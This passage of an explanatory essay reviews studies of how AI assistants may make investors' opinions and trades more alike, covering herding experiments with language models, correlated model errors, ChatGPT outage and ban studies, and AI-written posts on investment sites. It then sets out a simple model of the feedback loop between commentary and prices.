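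A general instruction to make money had no such effect. Hansen and Lee also gave the models profiles, including a professional trader trained to maximise profits for the firm and a robo-adviser that used all available information, but the results were similar to those without one. Raising the stakes to a million pounds per unit of play money also changed very little. A trading firm that wanted its model to herd would therefore have to work out when herding is profitable, which is the main difficulty outside a laboratory.

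If firms did manage it, the outcome would be mixed. Hansen and Lee simulated markets of 100 rounds with traders who behaved like those in the experiments. The models that herded when it was optimal usually brought the price to its true value fastest, but a few cascades started from wrong signals, and in the worst case the final price was off by 99.99 out of 100. Ordinary models were slower in the typical run but avoided these large errors.

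#### The signals were independent

The experiment provides little evidence about correlated response because the computer drew a separate signal for every trader. Models that follow varied signals will make varied trades, but if a million people get their signal from the same few assistants, which draw on the same articles, following it will put them all on the same side of the market. Hansen and Lee similarly argue that if traders rely on AI to judge whether news is good or bad, their signals could become more alike and markets more correlated.

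One variation of the experiment shows how easily this interpreting step can fail. With an unsure market maker, the models followed their signals 98.5% of the time when good signals were green and bad ones red, but only 50.8% of the time when the colours were reversed, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. The reversed colours match the convention on Chinese exchanges, where red means a rising price. At least in this case, the models didn't all make the same mistake. Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time, Llama 3 sometimes herded, and Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

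### Copying a written opinion

An assistant is much more likely to see other investors' opinions in words, such as an analyst's rating, than as a list of trades. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) tested how such ratings affect models' own. They collected 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies from Yahoo Finance, each with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish in its first sentence. They then asked GPT-5, GPT-4, two Claude models and fifteen open models to rate each company from three versions of the report: the original, one without the first sentence, and one with a fake rating that differed from the analyst's.

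| How often the model's rating matched | Analyst's rating, shown | Analyst's rating, removed | Fake rating, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 95.9% | 89.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.6% | 79.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.3% | 84.4% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 78.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 11.5% |

The high figures in the first column are weak evidence of copying, because the rest of the report argues for the analyst's conclusion and a model could reach it without copying, as the second column shows. The fake ratings are a better test. When shown no rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports, so it could have matched a different rating on its own at most that often. It matched the fake rating 33.5% of the time, so the fake rating must have changed its answer on at least a fifth of the reports. By the same reasoning,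 Gemma 7B may not have copied the fake ratings at all. On average, the models matched the fake rating 38% of the time, and larger models weren't reliably less influenced by it.

Hu and Zhao call this herding, and it is close to the strict definition, with the report's evidence as the private signal. I think a human reader who did the same could sometimes be rational, because an analyst who has studied a company for years probably knows things that aren't in the report. In this sample, though, the ratings were nearly useless. 72% were bullish and only 26 of the 8,868 were bearish. When Hu and Zhao compared the ratings with how the shares then performed, the analysts were right 33% of the time, and so were the models that saw their ratings. Answering "neutral" every time would have been right 40% of the time.

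Copying therefore reduced the models' accuracy very little, but it replaced slightly different opinions with the same optimistic one. Hu and Zhao also tried deleting every sentence that contained a strongly opinionated word. This raised GPT-4's accuracy to 35.9% and GPT-5's to 34.2%, still worse than always answering "neutral".

The two experiments suggest that models absorb other people's written opinions but overlook their actions. The opinions matter more for AI commentary.

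### Counting independent opinions

If ten assistants all recommend a stock, how many opinions is that? The answer depends on how often they are wrong together. Suppose each of *N* forecasters makes errors with the same variance σ² (a measure of their typical size), and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one forecaster's error is no guide to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the average forecast's error is

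(1/*N*²) × [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] / *N*

The first term in the brackets comes from each forecaster's own error and the second from all the pairs. If the forecasters were independent, the variance would be σ²/*N*. The effective number of forecasters is therefore the number of independent ones who would do equally well:

*N*eff = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians have used this formula since at least the 1960s, because interviewing ten people on the same street is less informative than interviewing ten from across the country. Ten forecasters count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a million forecasters count as no more than two.

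### Three models, 24 stocks

The most direct evidence on live stock recommendations comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. On 189 occasions, all three gave either a Buy or a Sell call on the same stock on the same day. Unanimous Buys made up 97.0% of these cases in calm markets and 95.6% when the Nasdaq-100 had fallen over roughly the previous month.

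The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03 independent voters. The models were right 60.1% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time, because two models would have had to make the same mistake at once for the majority to be wrong. This figure comes from 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is the accuracy of each model. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, so the second and third models did not improve accuracy.

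The figure of 1.03 is less damning than it sounds. If three people who had never met each recommended every stock for their own reasons, they would all be right when a stock rose and all wrong when it fell, so the correlation of their errors would be exactly 1. When calls are almost identical, a correlation near 1 is nearly automatic and doesn't show why the models agree. Zhang also reports Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for how often each model rates stocks a Buy. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the models averaged 0.64.

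Sell made up 1.8% of Claude's calls, 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's. If their calls had been independent at those rates, all three would have been Buy about 65% of the time, much less than 97%. Some of the difference could be real similarity, but the selection of days also matters. Zhang left out Holds, so a day with two Buys and a Hold doesn't count as a disagreement, and the days on which all three calls were Buy or Sell were probably the clearest cases. The study also covers only one market with one large sell-off, and one person chose the stocks and ran the system.

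Another problem with using this result as evidence for the price loop is that these models were bullish after both rises and falls, whereas Claim 2 is that commentary is bullish after rises and gloomy after falls. A model that recommends buying every day may push prices up, but its advice doesn't change when the price does, so it adds nothing to the loop gain and, if anything, supports prices in a sell-off.

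The pattern does appear in the models' full sets of calls, but more weakly. After market falls, DeepSeek's share of Buys dropped from 82% to 68%, Gemini's from 97% to 88% and Claude's from 100% to 98%. The drop in Buys was also mistimed, since the stocks in the study rose more often after market falls (62% of the time) than in calm periods (53%). So the agreement was very strong but the trend-following was fairly mild, and a price loop would need both agreement and trend-following.

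### Why models agree

One explanation is that companies train their models on much the same public text. If most of what people have written about a large technology company is favourable, every model will learn that favourable view. A less obvious explanation is preference training, in which a developer collects pairs of answers, marks the better one in each pair, and trains the model to make that answer more likely.

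In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects a crowd of models. They simulated a prediction market, in which traders buy contracts that pay out if a particular answer is right, so the price can serve as a forecast. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Each copy started with $100 and bet on questions with two possible answers, taken from a test of common misconceptions.

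The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a single copy, and forty copies did no better than five.

To test whether preference training was responsible, the researchers compared versions of the same model from before and after it. For one open model, Tulu 3, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the version with 70 billion weights. This is likely because preference training concentrates a model's answers. As an invented example, copies that split 60 to 40 on a hard question before the training might split 95 to 5 afterwards, and if the popular answer is wrong, nearly all of them are now wrong together. The training also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%. A developer would accept that tradeoff,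 because each answer is more likely to be right and the harm from shared errors appears only when many people rely on the same model.

Errors were less correlated across four model families from different developers (0.40) than between copies of one model (0.68). Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without any loss of accuracy.

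These results apply better to many investors using the same assistant than to Zhang's case, where the three models came from different companies. The before-and-after comparisons all involve copies of one model, so they don't show that preference training makes rival companies' models more alike. The questions also aren't about finance. They are about misconceptions, where models trained on the same web pages could be unusually likely to make the same mistakes.

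Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models from different developers on a much larger scale, using the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to about 14,000. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same answer on questions both got wrong. In the larger group, this happened 42% of the time, compared with the 13% that would be expected from random guessing. In the smaller group, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

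Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and designs. Some of this overlap may be harmless, because when the answer key is wrong, good models agree on the right answer and are all marked wrong. A strong model's few remaining errors are more likely to be of this kind. If the rest of the overlap is real, though, assistants could become less varied as they improve, even if no company copies another.

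Kim and colleagues also simulated what happens when many organisations rely on these models. Each of 20 employers picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Random rankings are an extreme comparison, because some applicants are unsuitable and good human recruiters would also agree about them. Similarly, three assistants may all rate a company highly because it is a good company.

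An investor who checks one assistant's answer against another's gets the equivalent of 1.4 independent opinions at the 0.40 correlation that Begin and colleagues found between model families. At Zhang's 0.96, the investor gets the equivalent of 1.02, so the second answer makes the investor more confident while adding almost no information.

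## What happens to trading when investors use AI

Similar answers from similar models affect prices only if investors trade on them. Claim 3 is that investors do trade on them, and in the same direction. Claim 4 is that these trades push prices further than the information warrants. Both claims are hard to test because exchanges don't record which trades followed a conversation with an AI. Comparing investors who use AI with those who don't wouldn't settle the question, since the users may have been more eager to trade to begin with.

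Economists have used ChatGPT outages to study how the assistant affects trading. An outage cuts off millions of users at once, usually for a technical reason such as a software bug or an unstable database, while the stock exchange stays open. If trading changes during the outage, the loss of ChatGPT is a likely cause.

### Do investors follow the AI's reading?

*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (WashU Olin Business School, 2025) describes a study that compared investors' trades with AI-generated sentiment scores. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had traded in line with such scores for years before ChatGPT, presumably because they already had similar tools. Retail investors began to do so almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and the alignment dropped during ChatGPT outages.

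This supports claim 3, but it says little about claim 4, because the AI's reading may be correct.

Unlike the outage studies, *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on a record of real users' questions and the answers they received. On days when the answers about a stock were more positive, the stock tended to do better. The price rise could have produced the positive answers, or the answers could have led people to buy, and a same-day correlation can't separate these two halves of the price loop. Wu, one of the researchers, writes in an article from CUHK Business School that the AI mostly echoes the market's existing mood, but that users who trust it could push the price up.

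Ecker's team also found that most of the variation in the answers came from differences between users. This weakens the idea that a million people all receive the same signal, although two answers can differ in many details and still favour the same stock.

### Twenty-one outages

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. They lasted from 16 to 390 minutes, with an average of about 101. For each stock, the study compares every five-minute interval during an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, excluding days that also had outages. For example, it compares the outage that began at 12:41 on Monday, 20 March 2023 with the 13th, 14th, 16th and 17th, because ChatGPT had also failed on the 15th. Comparing each stock with itself at the same time of day controls for fixed differences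 between companies and for regular patterns within the trading day.

The trading data don't identify who placed an order, so the study by He uses the price to infer it. Retail orders are often filled off the exchange at a fraction of a cent better than the best public price, so a purchase at $53.998 probably came from a retail investor. The sample excludes stocks with little retail trading and has about 1.56 million five-minute observations on 2,340 stocks.

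| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −15% |
| Effective spread (the cost of trading immediately) | −4.4% |
| Price volatility within five minutes | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to a company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

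Retail trading fell during ChatGPT outages, which shows that some investors depended on it. The fall remained when He excluded days with company news, days with major economic releases, and the shortest outages. A placebo test that dated each outage a day earlier produced no significant effect.

Stocks also moved together less during outages. He used principal component analysis to find the single pattern of joint movement that explains the most variation across stocks. Across the whole market, this first common factor explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns on the comparison days and 11.4% during outages. Within industries, the figures were 20.8% and 14.1%.

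The explanation proposed by He is that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. It builds on a 1991 argument by the economists Lee, Shleifer and Thaler that when small investors make the same mistake in many stocks at once, they create a risk that nobody can avoid by diversifying.

The evidence on investors' beliefs is weaker. Three measures of disagreement rose during outages, but all three infer disagreement indirectly, from unusually heavy trading in a stock. The rise is also hard to reconcile with the drop in retail trading over the same periods.

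A plainer test of claim 3 is whether retail orders became more lopsided, with nearly everyone buying or nearly everyone selling. He found no significant difference, but the balance between buying and selling fluctuated less when ChatGPT was available. This is some sign of coordination, but a much weaker one than if everyone had traded the same way.

The volatility result is also suspiciously large. Retail investors account for a minority of US trading, so it is hard to see how a 5.6% drop in their volume could cut market-wide volatility by 27.5%. ChatGPT might also have been influencing professionals, which would help explain the result, or the outages might have fallen on calmer days.

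The second explanation looks likely for the outage of 20 March 2023. Its comparison days came from the previous week, when bank shares were in turmoil after Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday the 10th. The market would probably have been calmer on the 20th with or without ChatGPT, and that outage accounts for over 9% of the outage minutes in the study. Dropping the outages that coincided with economic releases, as He did, doesn't remove turbulent comparison days. With only 21 outages, a few weeks as turbulent as that of the 13th could produce a good part of the 27.5%.

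### Leaning against the overnight move

Retail investors as a group tend to trade against a stock's overnight move, selling a little after a rise and buying a little after a fall. This tendency was more than five times as strong during outages. In a regression of retail order imbalance (roughly, purchases minus sales as a share of the total) on the overnight return, the coefficient was −0.003 on the comparison days and −0.017 during outages.

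On average, then, retail investors with access to ChatGPT were resisting the trend less, not chasing it. The effect on the price loop is much the same. Suppose an overnight rise in the instrument maker's shares would normally bring in 17 extra retail sellers, but brings in only three when ChatGPT is available. The 14 missing sellers affect the price in the same way as 14 additional buyers. He suggests that stronger resistance also explains why trading costs less during outages, since people who trade against a move supply the shares that others want to buy.

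Any link between this and the models' habit of extending recent returns is a guess. For much of this period, ChatGPT couldn't look up the morning's prices for most users, because the free version had no web search until 2024. Users could have described the move themselves, or they could have been asking about something else. The study has no record of their questions, so it can't show whether ChatGPT gave advice that favoured the trend or drew people's attention to the day's news and away from the price.

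### Overreaction or information

Claim 4 requires correlated trades to push prices too far, which they don't necessarily do. The usual test is to see whether the price comes back. After a sell-off, it should recover if investors overreacted and stay down if they sold because they knew something.

He applied this test separately to periods when retail investors were net sellers and periods when they were net buyers. In the table below, a positive number means that the price went on to move the way they had traded, and a negative number means that it went the other way. (The outage rows add the study's estimate of the difference during outages to its estimate for ordinary periods.)

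| Retail investors were | ChatGPT | After 5 minutes | After 15 minutes | After 3 days | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Available | 0.009 | 0.010 | −0.196 | −0.191 |
| Selling | Down | −0.004 | −0.020 | 0.288 | 0.099 |
| Buying | Available | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.160 | 0.239 |
| Buying | Down | 0.014 | 0.017 | −0.385 | −0.045 |

When ChatGPT was available, prices fell slightly within minutes of retail selling and recovered within days, as expected after an overreaction. During outages, there was no such recovery. The study concludes that ChatGPT leads retail investors to overreact together. The effect was weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, which fits the idea that ChatGPT's answers are most alike when it has little information.

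A reversal can also happen without overreaction, because investors who supply shares to impatient buyers earn a small reward when the price falls back. He therefore split the selling into a part that followed from earlier order flow, a part that followed from earlier returns (a stand-in for supplying shares), and a remainder. The reversal was mostly in the remainder. It is reasonable to call the remainder overreaction, but it also contains everything else that the first two parts didn't capture.

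The buying rows are a bigger problem for this interpretation. When ChatGPT was available, retail buying preceded gains that were still there five days later. When it was down, buying preceded losses over three days. This difference is statistically stronger than the matching one for selling (t-statistics of −2.79 and 1.87, respectively). Taken literally, the results imply that ChatGPT made retail investors worse at selling and better at buying.

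He focuses on sales because he thinks they are more likely to reflect deliberate thought, since people can buy any of thousands of stocks that catch their eye but can sell only the ones they own. That is a fair argument, but the worry about cheerful recaps is mostly about buying, and the study found no overreaction in purchases.

The design has limits, including some that He acknowledges. The data contain no prompts or answers, so we don't know what ChatGPT told these investors. They also contain no individual accounts, so the study can't show that the people who stopped using ChatGPT were the people who traded differently. The data cover only one provider, so if some investors switched to Claude or Gemini during an outage, the true effect of AI is larger than the estimates.

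The estimates could also be off in either direction because people who lose ChatGPT at work may have more or less time to trade. Outages are also short, so the design shows how investors behave when they lose a familiar tool for an hour or two, not how they would behave if it had never existed.

### The same facts, read the other way

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion from very similar facts in the first outage study, *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* They examined eight outages between February and August 2023, probably many of the same ones. Trading volume, price impact and volatility all fell during the outages, and their 2024 working paper found that spreads fell too.

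A dealer who buys shares from someone with better information tends to lose money when the news gets out. When she suspects that her customers know more than she does, she therefore changes her price more after each trade and charges a wider spread. If the informed customers leave, price impact and spreads should shrink. One interpretation is that they shrank during outages because ChatGPT had been helping people trade on real information. Another is that the market works better without a crowd of investors making similar mistakes. The fall in price impact doesn't show which interpretation is right, because both predict it.

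Other details favour Cheng and colleagues, at least for their period. The drop in volume was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, when there was something to analyse. It was also larger for companies owned by institutions that trade frequently. And it appeared only about 30 minutes into an outage, according to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. If investors were using ChatGPT to place orders, volume should have dropped at once, so the delay suggests that they use it for research beforehand. (The article puts the drop in volume at roughly 10%, while another from SMU puts it at 6%.)

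Hedge funds seem to profit from using generative AI. According to *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), those that adopted it earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year more than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. Other kinds of fund gained nothing. Prices also became more efficient, though the gap between informed and uninformed investors widened at first.

Cheng and colleagues also report that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the outage comparison. They estimated how much AI-assisted trading each stock normally attracts from how much its volume fell during outages, then compared stocks that attract a lot with stocks that attract a little. The two groups could differ in many other ways.

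Both studies may be right if the effect of AI changes as more traders use it. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI gives each trader better information but also makes traders' errors more alike. The better information matters more at low levels of use, but beyond some point the shared errors do. Like the other two studies, the paper uses outages, and it finds that prices took longer to absorb information while ChatGPT was down. Stocks more exposed to ChatGPT became more efficient after its launch, but the gains peaked after about ten and a half months, which would be October 2023. The outages in the study by Cheng and colleagues all came before then, while He's continue through 2024. Comparing He's outages before and after that date would be an easy way to test this explanation. It is attractive, but a single estimated peak is weak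 evidence for it, and many other things about markets changed during 2023.

### A month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, and the service stayed offline for about four weeks. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts wrote reports with fewer signs of AI writing and issued fewer earnings forecasts. The drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked AI-assisted, which makes it more likely that the ban was responsible. Forecasts also became less accurate, and share prices reacted more sharply to earnings announcements, presumably because investors knew less in advance.

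Spreads widened during the month-long ban but narrowed during the two-hour outages. Over two hours, the main change is who is trading, because the research analysts have already published is still available. Over a month, analysts produce less research, so dealers and investors have less information. The outages are therefore better evidence of AI's effect on trading, while the ban is better evidence of its effect on the supply of information.

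The ban has weaknesses as an experiment. It happened once, in one fairly small market, a few weeks after several American banks had failed and Credit Suisse had been rescued. An early version of *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) reported that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than others during the ban. That is a very large effect for a month-long chatbot ban, so other factors may also have contributed.

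Another study of the ChatGPT ban, by Even-Tov and colleagues, found that without ChatGPT, investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, with no change in performance. This weighs against the idea that ChatGPT makes investors more alike. The result seems to be about how well each person diversified, not whether people copied one another, but it suggests that ChatGPT had been nudging some investors towards safer portfolios.

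### Do prices now react too much to news?

If AI-driven trading pushes prices too far after news, investors who buy after good news and sell after bad news should start to lose money. Lopez-Lira and Tang tracked nearly the same trade in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, revised 2025). They gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all later than its training data, and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price in the short term.

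GPT-4 was good at judging what news meant for a company's shareholders. When Cigna abandoned its pursuit of Humana in December 2023, a commercial sentiment tool scored the headline as positive for Humana. GPT-4 classified it as bad news because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

The researchers then simulated a strategy for news that came out overnight. It bought stocks with good headlines when the market opened, bet against stocks with bad ones, and closed every position at the end of the day. Before costs, it earned an average of 0.34% a day. Most of the price reaction had happened by the opening, but prices kept drifting in the same direction for about two days, especially for small companies and bad news. So the market underreacted to the news. Few investors could have profited, because trading costs of 0.20% per round trip were enough to wipe out the gains.

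The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much the returns vary, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang have a model that predicts this decline. As more investors use AI to read the news, the first price reaction moves closer to where the price will end up, leaving less drift afterward. They describe the evidence as suggestive.

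The timing of the decline doesn't fit ChatGPT very well. More than half of it came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022. The researchers point out that GPT-3.5 was available from March 2022 and that hedge funds were adopting generative AI that year, so professionals could account for some of the early fall. Alternatively, the last quarter of 2021 may have been unusually good.

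For claim 4, the sign of the ratio matters more than the cause. A ratio of 1.22 is still positive, so on average prices were reacting too little to overnight headlines in early 2024. If AI commentary was pushing prices too far after news, the effect was too small or too rare to show up here.

The study excluded headlines that only reported a stock's rise or fall. That was sensible for its purposes, because such headlines contain no news about the company. But the price loop depends on this kind of text, such as a summary reporting that the instrument maker is up 11% in two days, and the study's findings don't cover such text.

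### AI-written posts on two websites

In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 57,581 articles from Seeking Alpha, an investment site whose editors review every article, and 64,848 posts and comments from WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for memes and very risky bets. The texts date from December 2022 to December 2024, and each discusses a particular company. They ran the texts through GPTZero, a commercial program that estimates the probability that AI wrote a text.

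The estimated share of AI-written content on Seeking Alpha rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to a peak of 13.7% in late 2023, then fell to about 3% after the site banned AI-written articles. On WallStreetBets it grew more slowly and reached 7.1% at the end of 2024. People there mostly used AI to start discussions, so its average share over the whole period was 12.5% for original posts but only 3.6% for posts and comments together.

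The researchers tested GPTZero on 1,000 posts and articles written before ChatGPT existed, along with AI imitations, and it was right 98% of the time. Small shares are still uncertain because earlier tests found that GPTZero flags up to 1% of human writing as AI. As much as a third of the 3% on Seeking Alpha after the ban could therefore be false alarms. The true share could also be higher, since a ban gives authors a reason to disguise AI text. The forum figure leaves out anything under about 50 words, and all of these numbers are two years old.

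#### Who used AI, and when

Seeking Alpha authors were 22% more likely to use AI when they wrote about a company for the first time in six months, and they used it more for companies with little news or analyst coverage. They seem to have used it to help research unfamiliar companies.

On WallStreetBets, none of this mattered. AI use was 44% to 55% higher than average when a stock had been in the top tenth for net retail buying over the previous three days. Among original posts alone, it more than doubled. This resembles claim 5, in which market activity becomes material for the next round of commentary, but here the trigger was a surge in buying, not necessarily a rise in price.

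#### What happened afterwards

The tone of AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha predicted returns. When an AI article was more bullish by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the stock's return over the next five trading days was 0.35 percentage points higher than after an equally bullish article by a human. The gain did not reverse over the following five days, so the articles probably contained real information rather than pushing the price up temporarily. Surprisingly, bullish articles by humans tended to come before slightly worse returns.

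AI posts on WallStreetBets had no such predictive power, but they influenced the discussion more than human posts did. The mood of the replies followed the mood of an AI post about twice as closely as that of a human post. In the five days after an AI post, the stocks discussed had higher trading volume and somewhat higher volatility. They were also more likely to have a "lottery" event, an extreme day when a stock made its largest gain in 21 trading days and that gain ranked in the top tenth of all stocks by the same measure. The odds of such an event were 44% higher after AI posts, which would raise a 2% chance to about 2.9%. Human posts had no significant link with these events.

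These findings are only associations, because the researchers did not control who used AI. The AI posts may have accompanied the trading frenzy without adding to it. This is a serious possibility on WallStreetBets, where people turned to AI when a stock was already attracting heavy buying, and such stocks are likely to trade wildly no matter who writes about them. The comparison adjusts for the stock's returns and volatility over the previous month, recent news and the number of posts, but apparently not for the buying surge. AI posts were also rare, appearing on only 0.18% of the days on which a stock could have had one. The findings are consistent with a loop in which AI posts affect prices, but equally consistent with excited investors using AI to write their posts.

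#### What the editors may explain

The researchers attribute the contrast between the two sites mainly to their rules and their readers. Seeking Alpha has more than 60 editors, who send articles back to the author until they meet the site's standards, usually within a day. The site pays authors and requires them to disclose their holdings. On WallStreetBets, posts appear instantly, often under a pseudonym, and the reward is approval from other users.

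Review could matter in at least two ways. Editors might improve AI-written articles by asking for evidence, or they might reject the bad ones, in which case the published articles would look informative even if most of what the AI wrote was poor. The study covers only published articles. On Seeking Alpha, the odds of a lottery event were about 29% lower after AI articles and about 31% lower after human ones. This hints that the site matters more than the author, although the AI figure is only marginally significant.

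The difference between the sites can't all be attributed to the editors, though, because the readers are so different. The average retail user of Seeking Alpha is a 46-year-old with $1.5 million to invest. In a 2020 survey of WallStreetBets users, 72% were under 29 and nearly half earned less than $50,000 a year. The sites also differ in their rules, pay and topics, and comparing them provides effectively one data point. A convincing test would need one site to change its review process while everything else stayed the same.

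Seeking Alpha's ban on AI-generated articles might have served as a natural experiment, but it left too few of them to analyse reliably, and most of the patterns found before the ban are not significant afterwards. By the researchers' measure, the AI-generated articles had been more useful to investors than the others.

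## When feedback between commentary and prices grows or dies out

The outage studies measured at most a single push, in which investors with access to ChatGPT traded a little differently and prices moved. A price loop also requires the push to repeat (claim 5). A repeated push can fade too quickly for anyone to notice, or it can carry a price far from fundamental value. The outcome depends mostly on the loop gain and on how quickly other traders correct a wrong price.

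### A small model of the loop

The model here is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Time passes in rounds, which could be days, and in each round

price change = *g* × (last price change) − *λ* × (last gap between price and fundamental value) + noise

Here *g* is the loop gain, and *λ* (lambda) is the correction rate, the share of the gap that traders who care about value close each round. If *λ* is 0.1, they close a tenth of it. The noise is everything else that moves the price.

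Suppose a rumour pushes a share $1 above its fundamental value, with *g* at 0.3 and *λ* at 0.1. In the next round, readers of the commentary add 30 cents and value traders take off 10, so the gap grows to $1.20. In the round after that, readers add only 6 cents because the last change was 20 cents, while value traders take off 12, so the gap starts to close. The table shows the same $1 shock at other gains.

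| Loop gain | Gap after 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Highest gap | Lowest point afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | Stays above value |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 1.20 | Stays above value |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1.65 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 2.34 | 2.27 | −0.72 | 2.59 | −1.56 |

At 0.3, the loop temporarily makes the mistake a fifth larger, but the effect almost disappears after ten rounds. At 0.6, the price overshoots by much more and later dips slightly below fundamental value, because falling prices also produce gloomy commentary. At 0.9, the rumour sets off a boom and then a slump larger than the rumour's initial effect.

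The exact limits come from rewriting the model in terms of the gap, *x*:

*x*(now) = (1 + *g* − *λ*) × *x*(one round ago) − *g* × *x*(two rounds ago) + noise

A pattern that multiplies the gap by *z* in every round fits this equation if *z*² − (1 + *g* − *λ*)*z* + *g* = 0. Disturbances die out when both solutions for *z* are smaller than 1 in absolute value, which requires *g* to be under 1, since the two solutions multiply to *g*, and *λ* to lie between 0 and 2(1 + *g*). The upper limit on *λ* rules out value traders who overcorrect so strongly that each correction leaves a larger error than the one before. This limit is unlikely to matter much in practice.

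The price starts to swing at gains well below the level that makes the loop unstable. With *λ* at 0.1, it begins to overshoot in both directions at a gain of about 0.47. If nobody trades on value, so that *λ* is zero, a $1 shock grows to 1/(1 − *g*) dollars and stays there.

The surgical instrument maker from earlier fits this model fairly well. Its price rose $4 on Tuesday, $2 more than the contract justified. Wednesday's further $1.50 rise implies a gain of 0.425 if *λ* is 0.1, since 0.425 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.5. The price would then peak at $55.79 on Thursday and return to within a dollar of $52 about two weeks after the contract. Readers in this example react to the whole $4 rise, including the justified half, so good news can start the loop as easily as a rumour.

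### What sets the gain

To illustrate how large the gain might be with invented numbers, suppose that readers of AI commentary do 5% of the trading in a stock, and that after a 1% rise their purchases exceed their sales by 10% of what they trade. Their net buying is then 0.5% of all trading. If net buying of 1% moves the price by 0.2%, the readers raise the price another 0.1%, so the gain is 0.1. For the gain to reach 0.6, the readers would need to do 30% of the trading, or their net buying would need to be 60% of what they trade.

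Commentary is only one source of feedback. Trend-following funds add to the gain, as do stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. Investors who trade against recent moves reduce the gain, so AI also raises it by making them do less of this, if it has that effect, as He found for overnight moves.

The gain also varies across stocks and over time. The same order moves the price further in a panic, when dealers withdraw, and in the stocks of small companies, which have few buyers and sellers. People also ask more questions about a stock that has just jumped. The gain can therefore average 0.1 and still be much higher for a small company on a volatile afternoon.

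AI could raise *λ* as well. If an investor asks an assistant what a company is worth and then sells because the answer is below the price, the assistant has helped correct the mispricing. The net effect therefore depends on whether AI increases trading on value more than trading on the trend. Experiments have produced conflicting results on this, partly because some of them give the models a fundamental value to trade on.

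### Buying ahead of the readers

*Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) shows that well-informed speculators may not contribute to *λ*, although economists usually expect them to sell what is too expensive and buy what is too cheap. Positive-feedback traders buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Someone who buys because a summary turned bullish after a rise is indirectly one of them. A speculator who knows about these traders can make more money by buying early, so that the price rises and draws them in, and then selling to them, than by selling at the first sign of overpricing. More well-informed speculators could therefore make prices more volatile.

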